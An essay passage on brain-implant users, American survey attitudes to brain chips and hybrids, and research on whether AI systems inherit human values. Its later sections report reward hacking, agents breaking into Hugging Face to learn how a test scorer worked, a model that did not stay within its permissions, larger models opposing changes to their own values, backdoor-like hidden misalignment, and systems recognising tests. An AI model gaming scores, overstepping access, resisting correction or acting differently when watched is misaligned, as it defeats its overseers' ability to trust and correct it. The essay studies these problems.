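One patient who wrote to Gilbert felt detached from herself and became suicidal after receiving an implant in a trial for depression. Her doctors wanted to remove the device, but she refused because she thought it had not yet had time to work. They told her that she was not competent to decide, although her long emails seemed perfectly rational to Gilbert. Her refusal might have been a symptom if stimulation had altered her judgement, but otherwise removing the implant would have overridden the decision of a sane adult. An implant meant to change how someone thinks would raise this difficulty for every user, because it would have changed the person deciding whether to keep it.

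### Neuralink's participants

The best-known implant users today are in Neuralink's trials, and the public hears most of their stories through the company. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays the company's January trial update, which describes a few participants. Noland Arbaugh has gone back to school to study neuroscience. Sebastian, a 23-year-old medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day to revise for exams and annotate papers. Audrey makes digital art and hopes to open a gallery. Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm.

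There is no reason to doubt that the implants have transformed these lives. But Neuralink chose who could join the trial and then whose stories to tell, and it has little incentive to feature someone like Galvin. The stories are also about people who can study, draw or feed themselves again, with no mention of becoming partly a machine.

Like Leggett, they depend on the company that made their implant. A student who uses his implant for 17 hours a day would lose his main way of working if the company failed. Neuralink is much richer than NeuroVista was, so this is less likely to happen soon, but a 23-year-old man may need the device for sixty years.

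### What Americans say about brain chips

The most detailed survey on enhancement is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022). Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults from 1 to 7 November 2021 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*). It asked about implants that might let people "far more quickly and accurately process information" (Pew Research Center, *Computer chips in human brains*).

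Of those asked, 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good, and 31% were not sure. 20% would want such a chip themselves. When Pew asked people to choose between two statements, 63% said the idea "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", and 35% said people are always trying to better themselves and this is no different.

The same people were far more welcoming when a chip had a medical purpose:

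| Use of the implant | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring movement to paralysed people | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |

Sixty-four percent favoured chips to treat age-related mental decline. Such chips might be the easiest route from treatment to enhancement. A company could sell a woman with early dementia an implant that restores her memory, and its next software update could take her past what she could do at thirty, even though she never asked for an enhancement.

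Enhancement would be more acceptable to 59% of respondents if users could turn the effects on and off, and to 53% if the chip needed no surgery. A hybrid in the strict sense could not meet the first condition, because switching off the machine would also switch off some of the person's own memory or reasoning. The public is therefore most open to implants that stay separate from the person.

Some answers bear on the keep-up argument. Six in ten respondents expected that if chips became widespread, most people would feel pressure to get one, and 57% thought chips would widen the gap between rich and poor. Only 24% believed chips would improve people's decisions, while 31% expected worse decisions and 42% expected no difference. Musk presents merging as a way for people to keep control of their future, but many respondents seem to have expected it to be more like a job requirement.

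### Support for banning hybrids

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked 1,232 Americans about bans in late 2021 as part of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives figures for 2023.

| Support for a ban on developing... | 2021 | 2023, "global ban" |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 71% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 72% |
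| Sentience in AIs | 58% | 70% |

In 2023, 59% also opposed uploading human minds to computers. Opposition to hybrids was about as high as opposition to sentient AI, which suggests that people may not accept merging just because the result would be partly human.

The rise from 2021 to 2023 is probably smaller than it looks. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning sentient AI in the main AIMS surveys rose only from 58% to 62% over the same period. Much of the jump to 70% may therefore come from the different wording and sample. AIMS percentages also can't be compared directly with Pew's, because AIMS leaves out people with no opinion when it calculates agreement. Pew kept the 31% who were unsure, and without them the 56% who called brain chips a bad idea would become 81%.

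Survey results also depend on who is sampled. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and her colleagues asked the same questions of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people and of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In the representative sample, 66% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample.

People may oppose a technology because they distrust its makers. In 2023, only 27% of Americans trusted an AI's creators to keep control of it, and 23% trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, according to the Sentience Institute. Someone who thinks a merger would be wonderful in principle could still want to ban it because they distrust the companies that would build it, and Leggett's experience would give them no reason to change their mind.

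### Kinship as a choice

Sutton remarked that we can choose whether to count AIs as part of humanity, and these surveys suggest that most Americans do not seem eager to do so. But respondents were asked what to permit, which is a different question from who counts as human. Many countries ban human cloning, but a cloned baby would still be human. People may likewise want to prevent hybrids and still be willing to treat an existing one as a person. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, although most respondents did not want anyone to build them.

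Sutton's view also leaves open who gets to choose. All these figures come from the United States, but a machine that took over the world would affect everybody. AI researchers have more influence than the public over what gets built, and a few, like Sutton, have spoken in favour of successors. We can't tell from his interviews how many of his colleagues agree.

A poll also cannot show that people are choosing rightly, since majorities have often refused to treat other human beings as equals. If membership in humanity depends on some fact, such as ancestry or shared values, a survey records only what people believe about that fact. The public's answer helps decide who belongs only if membership works like adoption, in which existing members choose whom to accept, and then a refusal counts as much as an acceptance.

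Defenders of merging can reply that people get used to new technologies. Many found the idea of test-tube babies disturbing before the first one was born in 1978, and few do now. Leggett said that her implant felt "like an alien at first" and gradually became part of her everyday life.

This may happen with brain chips, but surveys show little sign of it so far. In 2016, 66% of Americans told Pew that they would not want a chip for much better thinking, according to McKnight's Senior Living. In 2021 the figure was 78%, although Pew had changed the question somewhat. In the later survey, 13% of the general public called the idea good. Among people who had heard at least a little about it, 19% called it good, but 55% still called it bad.

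The 2024 comparison gives only limited evidence that familiarity with AI makes people less cautious about it. On Prolific, 64% of participants had talked with a robot or an AI, against 29% of the representative sample, and the Prolific participants were less worried about AI. But Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to AI accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in caution about sentient AI, and that most of the gap came from factors they had not measured. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AIs, so greater familiarity had not made them more willing to accept AIs as members of the community.

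Even if almost everyone who merged with a machine came to approve of having done so, their approval would be hard to interpret. The writing assistants described earlier shifted people's opinions without most of them noticing, and a brain implant could do the same to a patient's opinion of the implant. To learn much from patients' approval, researchers would have to record what they wanted before the operation and keep in touch with those who later asked to have the implant taken out.

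## How human the values of today's AI systems are

Moravec expected robots to learn their goals from people. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so researchers can test whether they have learned anything like human values from it. In these tests, a "value" or "preference" is a pattern in what a system chooses or does, whether or not the system feels anything.

### What training could pass on

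The argument that AI systems inherit human values starts with their training text. To predict the next word of a quarrel or a letter of apology well, a language model has to capture a good deal about what people resent and forgive. Developers then train the model towards human approval. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will like, and developers train the model to give answers that the program scores highly.

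The case against is that both stages reward only outputs. Developers choose the text and the scoring rule, but they don't write whatever goals result, and different goals can produce the same outputs. If people rate answers to tax questions, for example, a model that gives correct answers will score well, but so will a model that gives answers the raters believe are correct. The two models differ only on questions the raters get wrong. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code.

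A model could also contain knowledge of what people value without acting on it, like the AI on the abandoned space station. If human values have as many necessary parts as Yudkowsky thinks, a model could inherit most of them and still lack one that matters.

### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented these in pairs to 23 language models and made each model answer A or B. They repeated questions with the order swapped, then fitted a formula to the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

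Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard function that converts such a gap into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the square root comes to 1, the model should pick the first outcome about 73% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Larger models' rankings of the outcomes were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training texts overlap, though developers also train their models towards similar ideas of a good assistant.

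Consistent rankings are not enough to make values human, since a chess program also ranks positions consistently. The models' preferences were mixed. Larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Like people, they discounted rewards steeply over the first months of delay and more gently after that. But OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and it valued people's lives differently depending on their country.

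To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues scored *N* lives saved as *a* ln *N* + *b*, with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each country. For example, if *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, one Japanese life scores 2.3. Ten American lives score ln 10, which is also about 2.3, so the model would treat the two as equal. They reported roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o.

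This result doesn't clearly count against inheritance. People have often valued foreigners' lives unequally, and a model that learns from human writing can pick up prejudice along with kindness. Still, the people who wrote GPT-4o's English training text would probably not have chosen this ranking.

### Whether these preferences affect anything

The method also forces the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured lives from some countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask. In another test, they changed only the order of the answer options or whether models replied with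 a number or in words. This often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

Other research on forced-choice questions is divided. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites one study in which models' survey answers became almost random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. It cites another in which cultural patterns grew stronger when models could answer freely.

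GPT-4o's neutral answer may not be its "real" preference either, since developers train models to say that all lives are equal. Which scale is more informative depends on the use, because someone asking a chatbot for its opinion can accept "no preference", but a system dispatching a city's last ambulance has to choose who gets it.

A better test is whether the preferences change what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured how seven newer models ranked outcomes and found the rankings consistent. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, in an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome would be funded.

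| Change to the task | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize, compared with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, compared with not urging it | 76.8% |
| Prize for a harmful cause, compared with no named prize | 40.5% |

A score of 50% means the change made no difference. The models wrote better when told to, but not when offered prizes they had ranked highly. This weakens the idea that the rankings are goals that drive a model's behaviour.

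It doesn't rule out the idea, because most of the prizes were lives saved, and a decent person might work just as hard to save Peruvians as Danes. In the last row, the models wrote worse when success would benefit a harmful cause, which suggests that an aversion to harm, probably from their training, carried over into their work. Mazeika and colleagues also found some link between how models rank options and how they act. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

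### Moral dilemmas, with people for comparison

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people decided whom a runaway car should hit. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models a version with 50 characters and asked about every pair. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

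Random noise around a single ranking can't easily explain such patterns. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the usual kind of noise implies that it will pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule by more than chance allowed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can break the rule without having cyclic preferences, and Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models.

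They suggest that each model contains several rankings, because it learned from millions of writers whose values conflict. Combining consistent rankings can produce inconsistent preferences, as it can in voting. If a model follows one of three rankings at random, A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three.

To estimate how many rankings a model uses, the researchers calculated an effective number,

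exp(−Σ *π*ₖ ln *π*ₖ),

where *π*ₖ is the share of choices that come from ranking *k*. Two rankings with equal shares give 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4.

| | Moral dilemmas | Which city is bigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 2.6 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
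| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |

The human figure combines many people, so most of these models were about as divided as a crowd, or more so, though Gemma 4 was less divided. Two models could each follow three rankings and share none of them, so a similar number of rankings doesn't mean similar values. The method also becomes unreliable at around five rankings.

The last column gives another reason to doubt that these rankings are values. OLMo appears to follow about five rankings of American cities by population, although the question has a correct answer. Those rankings are presumably different ways of guessing, and some of the moral rankings may be too.

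Khan and colleagues asked five models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries would, then measured how far the answers were from the real ones. With a simple instruction, the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries, and an automatically improved instruction reduced this to 1.94 times. A person from any of these countries was therefore still a better guide to another country's opinions than a model was. But the improvement shows that much of the gap came from the instruction, and the test measures both how well models imitate people and what the models value.

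### Bad code and broadly harmful behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training on one narrow task could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They took GPT-4o, which its developer had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

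Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of person who would secretly give a customer dangerous code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

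Other researchers have reproduced it by training models on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips and dangerous sports recommendations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also lists rewards that involve no harmful content among the causes, as well as reward hacking, including in the kind of training that companies use for real products.

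Some apparent cases may be measurement errors. A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice is only doing what it was trained to do, and a damaged model may give harmful answers because it has become incoherent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, designed a benchmark to exclude such cases. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers were responsible. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary if the training were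 repeated.

This weakens the case that human values will pass reliably to machines. GPT-4o had learned from human writing and human approval, but training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code undid part of the result. A kind person would not normally start recommending murder after a month of writing insecure software.

The bad training may not have erased the original values. *Activation Steering* found that adjusting the Llama model's internal activity could raise its honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the 56.3% it had scored before the bad training. The researchers took the adjustment from the well-behaved version, so whatever the model used to represent honesty had survived. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites a similar experiment, in which training on bad advice suppressed features linked to explaining and giving advice, and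 switching them back on made the model behave better.

The harmful behaviour may also come from human writing, which depicts swindlers and tyrants as well as good doctors. A model that learns to imitate all of them can easily be led to imitate a harmful one.

### How well builders understand their models

Sutton told Patel that designed intelligence would be intelligence "that we do understand how it works". Research on emergent misalignment can test this claim on current systems, because anyone who understood a model well should be able to predict and control the effects of training it on 6,000 examples of bad code.

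Nadaf came close to controlling misalignment in one model. He had the model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. This shared pattern existed before any training on bad data. When Nadaf blocked it throughout such training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to a model that had never been trained on bad data, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. Blocking or adding a random pattern of the same size had neither effect.

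Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Once the bad training was over, Nadaf could not remove the trait by editing the model's internal numbers. His own training runs also did not reproduce the original experiment's striking contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as course material. He studied only one model, with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

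Researchers are also getting better at predicting emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the bad training to predict which questions it would later answer badly. But researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Some attribute it to a harmful character that the model can already imitate, some to the intentions that the data imply, and some to a broad change being easier to learn than a narrow one. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against each other.

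Sutton would probably accept most of this. In the same interview, he called large language models "so uncontrolled, so unknown", and said that this makes them a poor way to do science. His remark about understanding therefore describes machines he hopes people will build. Patel was right to worry about handing power to today's systems, which people don't fully understand.

### Two failures and a repair in 2026

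In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits the case against inheritance well, because the agents pursued the score at other people's expense. But the test involved hacking, so it may have encouraged behaviour that the same agents would not show in a task such as drafting a letter.

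In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Employees overstep their authority too, so this alone does not show that the model has inhuman values. But it shows that a leading AI company, despite a strong commercial incentive, had not managed to train the model to respect its limits reliably. The company did find the problem in testing, before the public could use the model.

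In another, more encouraging result from August, automated researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research themselves, mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. If AI can do this reliably, builders could correct faulty values much faster than people could by themselves. However, someone has to notice a failure before it can be targeted, and a mitigated failure may still occur, only less often. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies for emergent misalignment merely hid it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger.

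### Agents that learn from their own experience

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that would keep learning from what happens to them. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far too big for people to teach a machine everything in advance. A language model's internal numbers stop changing once its developers release it, but an Oak agent's would keep changing for as long as it ran.

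This adds to the tension noted earlier between Sutton's technical views and his description of AIs as our offspring. His agents would learn mainly from the world, which would weaken the cultural inheritance that Moravec relied on. He told Patel that people could train one digital mind and use a copy as the starting point for the next, and that this would be "much more important than trying to learn from people". Each generation of machines would then inherit its knowledge mostly from earlier machines.

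Javed says that an agent's experience would include human culture and that agents should learn from it. That would preserve some of the inheritance, but an agent can learn about a culture without adopting its values. Its goals would depend on its reward, which Sutton described to Patel as "arbitrary". The reward might be winning in chess, or something to do with nuts for a squirrel. Sutton would add a reward for understanding the environment better, but he did not propose one for caring about people.

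Defenders of this approach could point out that children also learn from experience and grow up with human values. Sutton thinks imitation plays only a small part in how children learn. But children start with a human body and brain, and engineers would have to give an agent some substitute for these. Nobody knows how close that substitute must be for the agent to develop human values.

People would not necessarily understand such agents better, either. Oak's engineers would understand the learning method they wrote, but Sutton says an agent has to find its own concepts, because the right ones depend on the world it operates in and nobody can specify them in advance. Testing would also be harder. Researchers who test a language model today can expect the released version to have the same internal numbers next month, but an Oak agent that passed every test in March could learn something by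 June that changed its behavior.

Sutton himself sees a version of this danger. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorbs what they learn. He told Patel that this knowledge might contain "hidden goals" and could change the original AI or destroy it. So even an AI that began with human values might find it hard to keep them.

Oak Lab has not yet built the agent it describes, but if its approach works, tests of language models will be a poor guide to the values of the systems that replace them.

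### Why superintelligent systems could differ

Even a superintelligence built the same way as today's models could end up with different values. Training towards human approval works only when people can recognise a good answer. They can usually judge a recipe or a short program, but a superintelligence might propose an economic policy that no human expert could assess. For most of its important work, training would then reward answers that raters believe are correct, even when they are wrong.

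Tests could fail for a similar reason. A sufficiently capable system might recognize that researchers were testing it and give the answers they hoped for, even if it would behave differently outside the test. Current models are easier to study partly because they make careless mistakes during tests.

Trends across model sizes do not settle the matter. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more averse to coercive power, which is reassuring. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which could be useful or dangerous depending on whether those values were good. Both trends come from hypothetical choices made by models that are now old, and neither has to continue.

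Today's systems also have little power over people. A model that politely helps a user with her tax return depends on a company that can retrain it or switch it off. Nobody has yet seen how an AI treats people when it no longer needs their approval or they can no longer stop it.
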